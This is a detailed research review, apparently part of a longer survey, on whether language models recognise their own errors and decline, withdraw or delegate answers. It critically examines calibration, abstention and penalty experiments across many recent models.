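An earlier version used the M-ratio. Switching to the information measure reversed the comparison between models, and Mistral, the least accurate, appeared to have the most informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the program marking the answers often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers, compared with 26% of another's. With better marking, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence fell from most informative to third.

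In the July 2026 version, the rank correlation between accuracy and informative confidence is −0.80 on one set of questions, instead of the earlier −1, and zero on the other. With four models, −0.80 means little, because a random order would give a correlation at least that strong, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. Cacioli has dropped the claim that more accurate models have less informative confidence. A July 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites the inverted rankings from an earlier version.

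Several findings survived the new marking:

- The most informative model's confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty and the least informative model's removed 15%.
- All four models had their least informative confidence on science and technology.
- Higher temperatures lowered accuracy but hardly changed how informative confidence was for three of the four models.
- Models with more informative confidence gained more from abstaining on the half of the questions where they were least confident. Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 48% to 74%, while Gemma-2's rose from 63% to 80%.

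The last result partly reflects accuracy, because a model that gets more questions wrong has more to gain. At 50% coverage, Llama-3-Base could have gained at most 48 points and achieved 55% of that. Llama-3-Instruct gained slightly fewer points but achieved 59% of its maximum. The new information measure is easier to justify in theory than AUROC, but both rank the four models in the same order.

The marking isn't perfect yet either. In a further check, 18% of the answers that the improved program rejected were in fact correct.

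### Keep or withdraw, bet or decline

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, April 2026) tests whether models act on their uncertainty. It covers 20 models, from Google's small Gemma 1B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and has 524 questions in six areas. One question asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. Another asks whether "some students passed" is technically true if all 30 passed.

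In five of the areas, the model has to answer, then choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it is right. This follows Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, with the forced answer and the decision to withhold it in one exchange. The main score is the withdraw delta:

withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right).

A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a withdraw delta of 40 percentage points. When the only ratings are "keep" and "withdraw", AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the withdraw delta, or 0.7 in this example. Neither measure adjusts for how much the model knows.

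Cacioli describes three profiles:

- **Blanket confidence:** The model keeps at least 95% of its answers. Four Gemini models and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B did this throughout.
- **Blanket withdrawal:** The model keeps at most 10%. Only DeepSeek R1 did this. It withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in each of the five areas, although it got everything right in four of them.
- **Selective sensitivity:** The withdraw delta is at least 15 points. Eight models averaged this much, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 39.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 31.6.

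The other six models fit none of these profiles overall, and many models changed profile between areas. The classifications are also sensitive to the exact boundaries, since moving them by five points reclassifies 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

DeepSeek R1's withdrawals may not express doubt. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that R1 withdrew 37% of its correct answers while betting that they were right. No other model did both on more than 0.6% of questions. Cacioli recommends checking whether a model's choices carry any information about correctness before interpreting them. Four models failed this check: R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B. For 14 of the other 16, the decision to keep an answer was significantly related to whether it was right, though the average correlation was only 0.18.

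In the sixth area, models choose beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli interprets this to mean that the models judge their answers well afterwards but don't adjust their behavior beforehand. But Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 in this area, so answering directly was usually the right choice.

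### Are the most accurate models worse at spotting their errors?

Cacioli reports that the rankings for accuracy and withdraw delta are largely inverted. With R1 excluded, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for withdraw delta, while Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th and second. However, the inversion is weak at most. Given the published ranks of 12 of the 19 models, the rank correlation must be between −0.27 and +0.04 wherever the other seven fall, and a complete inversion would be −1. Cacioli also gives a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and withdraw delta, and the second analysis finds that accuracy explains only 3% of the variation. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* also cites the result from the four small models that Cacioli later dropped to support the inversion.

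Some accurate models ranked low for withdraw delta, but their scores depend on very few errors. The table gives the number of errors in four areas, calculated from the published accuracies. It omits the fifth area, which has no published accuracy but counts towards the average withdraw delta.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Learning (98) | Social (116) | Attention (60) | Executive (88) | Average withdraw delta |
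|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 28 | 15 | 6 | 19 | 5.1 |

Sonnet 4.6 has a withdraw delta of 93 in the executive area because it withdrew both of its errors and 6 of its 86 right answers. If all five areas count equally, keeping one of those errors would have lowered its average by 10 points and moved it from first place to fourth. Haiku 4.5 made only one error in the attention area, so whether it withdrew that answer changes its average by 20 points. The second analysis gives different withdraw deltas for some models, such as 14.5 instead of 5.1 for GPT-5.4 nano, perhaps because it pools the questions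 instead of averaging the areas.

Scores based on few errors are noisy, and a ceiling effect also lowers the scores of some accurate models. The learning area contains six trap questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong but kept and bet on all six answers. The three exceptions must be R1, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, since each made fewer than six errors in the whole area. Among the 17, the fewer other errors a model made, the more its score depended on the traps. GLM-5 made exactly six errors in the area, so all of them were traps and its withdraw delta could not be above zero. Six of GPT-5.4's seven errors were traps, which capped its withdraw delta at 14. Haiku 4.5 made seven errors besides the traps and could have scored up to 54.

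These problems don't explain the Gemini results. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 95% of its wrong answers and almost the same share of its right ones. But four of the five models with blanket confidence come from Google, so the pattern may reflect how one company trains its models rather than an effect of higher accuracy. Among OpenAI's three models, the most accurate also had the highest withdraw delta. A withdraw delta near zero doesn't show whether monitoring or control has failed. A fairer comparison of two models would use only questions that both got wrong, as Yang and colleagues do for calibration, and would need far more such questions than this battery provides.

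## Whether models decline the questions they would get wrong

A model that declines the wrong questions may have a problem with monitoring or with control, the two skills that Koriat and Goldsmith separated. Kumaran and colleagues designed an experiment that bears on both possibilities. It has four phases, all based on 1,000 multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA:

1. The model has to answer every question, and the researchers record its confidence.
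2. The model may decline.
3. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence, and check whether it declines less or more often.
4. The researchers tell the model how sure it must be before it answers.

The researchers ran the experiment on GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B. The third phase requires access to a model's internals, so they ran it only on Gemma, using 500 of the questions. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions.

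### How well the models chose

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer every one. When it could decline, it declined 56.6%, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong, so its selective accuracy was 69.1%. If it had declined at random, its selective accuracy would have been about 63.7%.

If the answers the model kept were the same in both phases, 33.7 of the 63.7 points it originally scored came from questions it later declined. It would therefore have been right on about 60% (33.7/56.6) of the questions it declined, giving up three right answers for every two errors it avoided. Some answers changed between the phases, so these figures are estimates. The table gives the same calculation for all four models.

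| Model | Right when forced to answer | Coverage with opt-out | Selective accuracy | Declined questions it would have got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 50% |

Coverage and selective accuracy here come from the published shares of right, wrong and declined replies. Kumaran and colleagues report some percentages that don't match those shares. For example, they give DeepSeek's coverage as 83%, although it declined 82% of the questions.

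All four models were only 7 to 13 percentage points more accurate on the questions they answered than on those they declined. This small gap is surprising because Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's answer-token confidence, after temperature scaling. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, then with that AUROC, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would give a selective accuracy of about 94%.

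The 0.90 comes from a separate set of 1,000 questions that the researchers used to choose the scaling temperature. The supplement gives much lower figures for the questions in the experiment.

| Model | Answer-token AUROC, calibration questions | Answer-token AUROC, test questions | Verbal AUROC, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
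| Qwen 80B | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Kumaran and colleagues don't explain the drop, which is similar for every model. Temperature scaling fits a single number, so it could hardly have overfitted 1,000 questions this badly. Perhaps the calibration step scored all four options for each question instead of only the chosen one, which would be easier because many of the other options are plainly wrong. The lower figures are the relevant ones because they describe the answers the models went on to give or withhold.

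Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.75 would still give GPT-4o a selective accuracy of about 82% at the same coverage. GPT-4o achieved 69%, so it made poor use of the information in its token probabilities when choosing which questions to decline.

### What predicts a decision to decline

To find out what the choices depended on, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of predictors into a probability:

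P(decline) = σ(β₀ + β₁C + β₂D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's answer-token confidence from the first phase, before it had the option to decline. D is the question's difficulty, measured as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got it right with the answer options shuffled. Later versions added another predictor, how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia. They also added a numerical summary of the question's meaning, in case GPT-4o had simply learned to decline certain topics.

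The researchers compared the predictors by pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when a predictor doesn't help. Confidence alone scored 0.106, difficulty 0.019, question meaning 0.017 and the Wikipedia match 0.005. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered GPT-4o's chance of declining by about 12 points. Once the regression included confidence, difficulty added almost nothing. Confidence also predicted abstention in the other three models.

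This is good evidence that the models' decisions are related to their confidence, but a pseudo-R² of 0.106 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The alternatives were also weakly measured, since the Wikipedia search found nothing for 320 of the 1,000 questions and the summary of meaning kept only 23% of the variation in the original representation. None of the predictors captured how obscure a question looks, which Ackerman found to be an important cue.

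The regression also gives the confidence at which each model declined half the time. Kumaran and colleagues put this threshold at 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. However, the coefficients they report for GPT-4o with confidence as the only predictor imply a threshold of 56%. The thresholds depend on the prompt, which included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry".

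### The influence of verbal confidence

After the first phase, the researchers also showed each model its own answers in a new prompt and asked it to rate how likely each was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's ratings had an AUROC of 0.55.

The models' verbal confidence ratings predicted abstention about as well as their token probabilities did. For GPT-4o, a regression that included difficulty and the other controls had a pseudo-R² of 0.153 with token probabilities, 0.148 with verbal ratings and 0.215 with both. In all four models, each measure improved the prediction even when the regression already contained the other. Verbal confidence was the better predictor for Gemma, which was the worst at choosing which questions to decline.

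GPT-4o's decisions followed two partly separate signals, one of which carried almost no information about whether the answer was right. This may explain much of the weak selection. Kumaran and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest that models can detect errors using information that their token probabilities don't capture. But a signal can influence abstention without carrying any extra information about correctness.

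Another of their analyses supports the same conclusion. They trained simple classifiers on Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token before its answer. The classifiers predicted both of Gemma's confidence measures fairly well, but they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 from token confidence. If the activations held any further information about correctness beyond the two confidence measures, it did not predict abstention at all.

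The same activations did predict which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after controlling for both confidence measures. The researchers recorded the activations before Gemma had seen an opt-out, and their other controls hardly reduced the effect. So something besides measured confidence influences Gemma's decisions, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open what it is.

### Steering Gemma's confidence

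A regression can't show that confidence causes abstention, because something else might affect both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's activations directly (activation steering). They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to the opt-out and 25 on which it only slightly preferred it. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a steering vector. Adding this vector while Gemma processes a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

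Gemma declined about 28% of the 500 questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The two steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40, where steering worked best.

Steering changed how often Gemma declined far more than it changed which questions it declined. Its selective accuracy was 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions and 59.2% when it answered 33.5%. Assuming steering did not change its answers, Gemma would have been right on about 51% of the extra questions it declined at the more cautious setting.

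The researchers then used a mediation analysis to split the effect of steering on abstention into the parts that passed through two intermediate steps. One step was a shift in probability from the opt-out to the real options, and the other was a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence. Each step's contribution is the effect of steering on that step multiplied by the step's effect on abstention. The total effect was −0.82 on the logistic scale. The shift in probability contributed −0.55 (67%), and the change in readiness contributed −0.22 (26%). A direct effect of −0.32 passed through neither step. The parts add up to more than the total because the logistic scale isn't linear.

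Kumaran and colleagues' experiment shows that one direction in Gemma's activations controls how readily it declines. Their conclusion that steering works mainly by changing confidence is less secure. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when the opt-out was more probable than every real option. The analysis therefore explains Gemma's choice largely by the probabilities that determine it. The researchers also chose the 50 questions used to build the steering vector partly by how likely Gemma was to pick the opt-out, so the vector may encode a general tendency to decline as well as, or instead of, doubt about an answer. Building the vector from the first phase, which had no opt-out, would be a cleaner test.

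### Telling the models how sure to be

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to silently estimate the probability that their answer was right, and to answer only if that probability was above a threshold T. Otherwise, the models were to ask an all-knowing "oracle" for help. The researchers varied T from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

Higher thresholds made all the models decline more questions. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.105, and adding the model's confidence from the first phase raised this to 0.241. The instructed threshold and the model's confidence had about equally strong effects.

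A model that followed the instruction perfectly would switch from answering to declining where the threshold equals its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues estimated where each model actually switched. For GPT-4o,

T₅₀ = −97.6 + 1.80C,

where C is its confidence in percent and T₅₀ is the threshold at which it declines half the time. At 80% confidence, T₅₀ is about 46%. GPT-4o would therefore usually decline if told to answer when more than 60% sure, even though its confidence was well above that. The published T₅₀ at 80% confidence is 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

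The published figure that makes DeepSeek look nearly ideal leaves out the effect of difficulty, so it describes a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 runs. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's coefficients give a T₅₀ of about 96%, which would mean it answers too often. These comparisons also depend on the researchers' scaled version of confidence, which the models never receive.

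Raising the threshold by 10 points increased GPT-4o's selective accuracy by only about 1.1 points. In the second phase, the warning about missing answers might have made GPT-4o decline for the wrong reason. But selection was also weak with the threshold prompt, which contained no such warning, so the warning can't fully explain the weak selection in the second phase.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on how often Gemma declined. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can follow a threshold under a prompt chosen for that purpose, but provide little evidence of how it responds to an ordinary request.

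All four models are well behind today's best, and the researchers told them to reply with a single number, without reasoning first. A model that works through a question may discover that it doesn't know the answer. Multiple choice also makes the opt-out one of the options, so a model can pick it simply because no answer has a high probability, without assessing its own knowledge.

### The Delegate Game

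Ackerman's test with a teammate, the Delegate Game, covered 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Each model first saw 50 questions with its own answers, which were not marked right or wrong, and a record of which questions the teammate had got right. It then chose whether to answer each new question or delegate it to the teammate.

Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and its teammate gets 40% right. If the model delegates exactly the 50 questions it would get wrong, the teammate should get 20 of them right, for a team score of 70. If it delegates at random, the team scores between 40 and 50. A team score higher than either would get alone is therefore a sign that the model knows which questions to keep.

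Ackerman used science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, each in multiple-choice and short-answer formats. The main measure was the correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had answered correctly in the forced-answer baseline. A model that chose to answer exactly the questions it had got right would score 1.

Because models tend to skip questions that merely look hard, Ackerman removed the part of the correlation that several surface cues could explain. These cues included the subject, the answer type, the question's length, its share of symbols and digits and, for GPQA, its human-rated difficulty. For models whose token probabilities are available, the cues also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

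Many models still had a correlation clearly above zero, and newer models tended to do better. But the highest correlation on any of the four question sets was 0.3, and few models did well on all four.

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues gives even lower figures. If answers stayed the same between phases, the correlation between answering and having been right was 0.07 for Gemma, 0.09 for DeepSeek, 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Qwen, without any adjustment for surface cues. The corresponding unadjusted figure in the Delegate Game reached 0.32, according to an interim report on the project, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*

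Ackerman also compared the decisions with how uncertain each model had been in the baseline, whether or not its answer was right. Uncertainty was measured by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread evenly. After the same adjustment, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models thus acted on their uncertainty more consistently than they kept the questions they would get right, partly because their uncertainty predicted correctness poorly, with token probabilities giving an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75.

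### Misleading cues

The models also relied on misleading cues, which led them to delegate some kinds of questions they were better at. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy in the baseline. For example, several models tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

An earlier interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more detail. Sonnet preferred to delegate questions whose answer was a person, although it was about average at answering them. In one version of the game, it could see which of its earlier answers had been right. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same record and guessed which new questions Sonnet would get right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state, but its guesses helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated. After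 the analysis controlled for these guesses and the other cues, whether Sonnet had answered a question correctly in the baseline still predicted whether it delegated that question. For Grok 3, the same analysis fell just short of showing this link.

Asking models directly how confident they were gave worse results. Their confidence ratings followed surface cues more closely than their decisions in the game did, and in most cases followed their baseline uncertainty less closely.

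Ackerman also ran a version of the game in which the opt-out did not compete with the answers. Models first said only whether they would answer or delegate, and saw the question again if they chose to answer. For selected models that had done well in the main game, the link between uncertainty and delegation weakened but generally remained. This two-step design gives better evidence of self-assessment than a single choice among four answers and an opt-out.

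### Delegating too much or too little

A model may delegate the questions that are hardest for it and still score badly because it delegates too many or too few. In the first interim report, six of nine models were significantly more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than on the full set, typically by about 25 percentage points. On SimpleQA, without feedback on earlier answers, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate on the questions it kept, and only barely.

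The follow-up report traced much of this difference to the models' readiness to answer. In the form that Ackerman later published, the measure of readiness is

bias = W × t − R × (1 − t),

where W is the rate at which the model answers questions it got wrong in the baseline, R is the rate at which it delegates questions it got right, and t is the teammate's accuracy. Answering a question that it would get wrong counts for more when the teammate is good, and delegating one that it would get right counts for more when the teammate is bad. If W is 20%, R is 30% and t is 40%, the bias is 0.08 − 0.18 = −0.10, which means the model delegates too much.

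On this measure, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too much, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. The pattern was similar when the models could pass instead of delegating, so these errors don't seem to come from misjudging the teammate. On SimpleQA, the report attributes GPT-4o's poor result to answering too readily, and Claude 3 Haiku's and Claude 3 Sonnet's poor results to delegating too readily. DeepSeek's main problem was that too many of its answers changed from right to wrong between the baseline and the game.

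The bias also seems to depend on the developer. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on two sets of questions in two formats, and the models were significantly biased towards answering in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5, run without extended reasoning, had the strongest bias, which may explain its unimpressive results.

Some models that explained their decisions gave reasons that made little sense. Claude Opus 4.1 had no feedback on its earlier answers, but before delegating one question it claimed to have got 22% right, and before answering another it claimed 64%. Grok 3 handed questions to a teammate who had got only 5 out of 50 right, supposedly to see whether the teammate might know the answer.

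Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than the stronger player would have achieved alone, gaining 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most other teams would have scored substantially higher if the stronger player had answered every question.

### The Second Chance Game

To avoid an error, a model might need to know what answer it is about to give, as well as whether that answer is likely to be right. Ackerman used a second game to test whether models can predict their own answers. He shows the model a question from the baseline again without its earlier answer, tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To follow the instruction reliably, the model has to work out what it would normally say and then avoid saying it.

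Some answers change whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score is the extra share of answers that changed, divided by the largest possible increase:

score = (game change rate − control change rate)/(1 − control change rate).

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game scores 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

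A model could also raise its score without anticipating its answer, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or becoming less predictable. Ackerman ran three checks on the models that reveal token probabilities:

- On questions the model had got wrong, was it now right more often than chance?
- When it changed its answer, did it choose its original second choice more often than chance?
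- Was its choice no more uncertain than in the baseline?

A model that passed all three was hard to explain by any of the other strategies. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | Passed all checks | Passed all checks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no reasoning | Passed all checks | No clear increase in changes |
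| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | More uncertain | More uncertain |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite with reasoning | Didn't favour second choice | Didn't favour second choice |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No clear increase in changes | More uncertain |
| DeepSeek Chat | No clear increase in changes | Didn't favour second choice |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear increase in changes | No clear increase in changes |

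In the second check, according to the follow-up report, GPT-4o picked its original second choice 73% of the time when it changed its answer to a factual question. A random pick among the other three options would match that choice about 33% of the time.

OpenAI's models did best on this test but answered too often in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and knowing when to withhold it appear to be separate skills. The models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain in the baseline, whereas a person who could foresee their answer would find it easiest to avoid when it came to mind clearly. The models may be anticipating their answers in some other way, or the instruction alone may be enough to change an answer they were uncertain about.

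### Answer rates in medicine

If a model declines the questions it would get wrong, we might expect it to answer more questions in the subjects where it is most accurate. Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They generated short questions from a database of medical research and included "I do not know" among the answer options. Most questions asked for a number, such as which range contains the percentage of people with a disease who have a particular symptom.

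On 22,000 of these numerical questions, Claude answered 64% and got 61% of those right, while GPT-4 answered 96% and got 57% of those right. Across medical disciplines, the rank correlation between answer rate and accuracy was 0.12 for Claude and 0.43 for GPT-4, and neither was statistically significant. Avnat and colleagues conclude that how often a model answers doesn't reliably predict how accurate its answers will be.

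This is weak evidence that the models declined the wrong questions. The published p-values imply that the comparison covered only about 14 disciplines, so only a correlation above roughly 0.5 would have been significant. GPT-4 also answered almost every question, which left little variation to explain.

Another problem is that Avnat and colleagues measured accuracy only on the questions the models answered. A model that declined every question it would get wrong would score 100% in every discipline. It would answer a smaller share of the questions in disciplines it knew less about, but its accuracy would not vary, so answer rate and accuracy could not be correlated. The comparison needs a baseline for each discipline in which the models must answer every question.

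Other figures in the study suggest that Claude did have a slight tendency to decline harder questions, at least judging by GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 60% of the 13,867 questions that both models answered. Subtracting these from GPT-4's totals leaves 7,348 questions that it answered and Claude declined, and GPT-4 was right on only 51% of those.

In the same study, Avnat and colleagues also ran a small forced-answer test of 100 questions, with the answer choices in several orders. Claude averaged 64% right when it could decline and 59% when it could not, and GPT-4 averaged 56% and 53%. Neither difference was significant. Six doctors and medical students averaged 82% when they could decline and 78% after guessing on the questions they had declined.

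### Using a signal and having a good one

GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions and was right on 69% of those. If it had answered the same number but chosen them by its token probabilities, it would have been right on about 82%, assuming the bell curves used earlier. Perfect selection would have given 100%, since it could answer more than 43% of the questions correctly. Of the 31 percentage points it lost, about 13 came from not following its token probabilities and about 18 from those probabilities not fully separating the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

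Gemma answered 73% of the questions, and 57% of those answers were correct. Using its token probabilities to choose which questions to answer would have raised this only to about 60%, whereas perfect selection would have raised it to 76%.

The two failures need different remedies. GPT-4o's users can fix the first without changing the model, by discarding answers whose token probabilities fall below a cut-off, as Plaut and colleagues did with other chat models. The same procedure would do little for Gemma, because its confidence is too similar for right and wrong answers. Making Gemma more cautious, by steering or by instruction, mostly makes it decline more questions that it has about an even chance of getting right.

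## Whether models decline more when errors cost more

Describing more serious consequences for errors in a prompt can also make a model more cautious. The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues rely on this effect, as do people who warn a chatbot that a mistake could be dangerous. Researchers test for it by giving models the same questions under different penalties and counting how many they decline.

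### What a higher penalty should change

A model that follows the scoring rule answers when its probability of being right, p, is above the threshold t. A higher penalty raises t but does not change p, so coverage should fall or stay level. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. For example, if p is too low for a threshold of 0.5, it is also too low for 0.9. Moon uses both predictions to check whether models comply with a stated threshold.

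A model can pass both checks without complying, for example by declining everything. Coverage can also stay level because a model is confident in all its answers. Model C in the ten-question example is at least 99% sure of every answer, so it should answer all ten questions at any penalty below 99 points. Level coverage counts against a model only if its confidence in some answers lies between the thresholds.

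### An exam on which guessing paid

In early 2025, Ros-Arlanzón, Gutarra-Ávila and colleagues gave five models the final exams of four medical courses at Miguel Hernández University in Spain (*When AI models take the exam*, 2025). The questions had four options, and a wrong answer lost 0.25 or 0.33 points, depending on the course. The prompt stated the penalty, told the models to omit answers if unsure and asked them to maximise their score, but every model answered every question. The models averaged 8.75 out of 10, compared with 5.76 across 442 student exam scores.

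Answering everything was the right policy, so it doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the penalty. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 20% under the milder penalty and about 25% under the harsher one. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so guessing gained 0.06 points on average under the milder penalty and almost nothing under the harsher one. The advice to omit uncertain answers conflicted with the goal of a high score.

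The models left no questions blank, so their accuracy can be calculated from their scores. GPT-4o's lowest course score, 7.46 in respiratory medicine, means it got about 80% right. The students' accuracy can't be calculated this way because the published results don't separate blanks from errors. To learn whether the models respond to penalties, the examiners would have needed to deduct at least two or three points per error.

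### Penalties of up to 100 points

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, which imply thresholds from 9% to 99%. Its test, RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions were 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 school mathematics problems and the full Diamond set of GPQA science questions. Each prompt stated the penalty and asked for either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN".

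Stated confidence was nearly the same at every penalty, as it should be, but so was the abstention rate. At low penalties, the models' decisions were consistent with their stated confidence. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91% on Humanity's Last Exam, so by its own estimate it should have answered most questions until the penalty reached about 10. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched its stated confidence only 15% of the time.

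Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence was high enough. They divided each score by one plus the penalty, so that large penalties would not swamp the average. A model that answers everything with accuracy a then scores

[a − L(1 − a)]/(1 + L) = a − t,

its accuracy minus the threshold, and a model that declines everything scores zero. The table gives results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

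| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models gained but still scored below zero. For GPT-5-mini, applying the threshold to its own ratings recovered 84% of the loss, so most of the loss came from the decision whether to answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same step recovered only 40%. The rest came from wrong answers that it had rated above the threshold, which no rule based on those ratings could remove. On the easier GPQA questions, the gain averaged over all penalties was much smaller, with GPT-5-mini rising from 0.252 to 0.320.

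Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models almost never abstain seems too strong for GPT-5-mini, which probably declined a fair number of questions whatever the penalty. If it had answered everything, its score of −0.537 would imply an accuracy of around 40%, well above what its other results suggest.

The prompt may also have discouraged abstention, since the request for a "best answer" came immediately after the rule. A second version added that the models should use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and abstain if they were not confident enough. This version made almost no difference, but it kept the request for a best answer.

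### The same bet with and without a question

Perhaps the models can't calculate whether answering is worth the risk. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* by separating that calculation from the exam question. They first gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models still declined only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When a right answer earned a point and a wrong one had no penalty, they still declined some questions.

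The researchers then gave the models a gamble with the same payoffs and four options but no exam question, worded in 100 different ways. Where declining was always best, the models now declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently identify a bad bet, but mostly failed to when they also had to answer a science question.

Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by dividing the task into three steps: answer the question, estimate the probability that the answer is right, and calculate whether answering would gain points on average. They put the steps either in a single prompt or in three separate ones. The table shows average points per GPQA question when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost eight, so answering was worthwhile only if the probability of being right was above 89%.

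| Prompt | Average of six models | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −3.66 | −3.34 | −1.69 | −1.68 |
| Scoring rule stated | −3.47 | −3.21 | −1.74 | −1.41 |
| Three steps in one prompt | −3.43 | −3.29 | −1.94 | −1.68 |
| Three separate prompts | −1.31 | −0.05 | −0.52 | −0.23 |

Stating the rule or listing the steps barely helped. Separate prompts helped a great deal, even for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they reply. The models also calculated expected values far more often with separate prompts.

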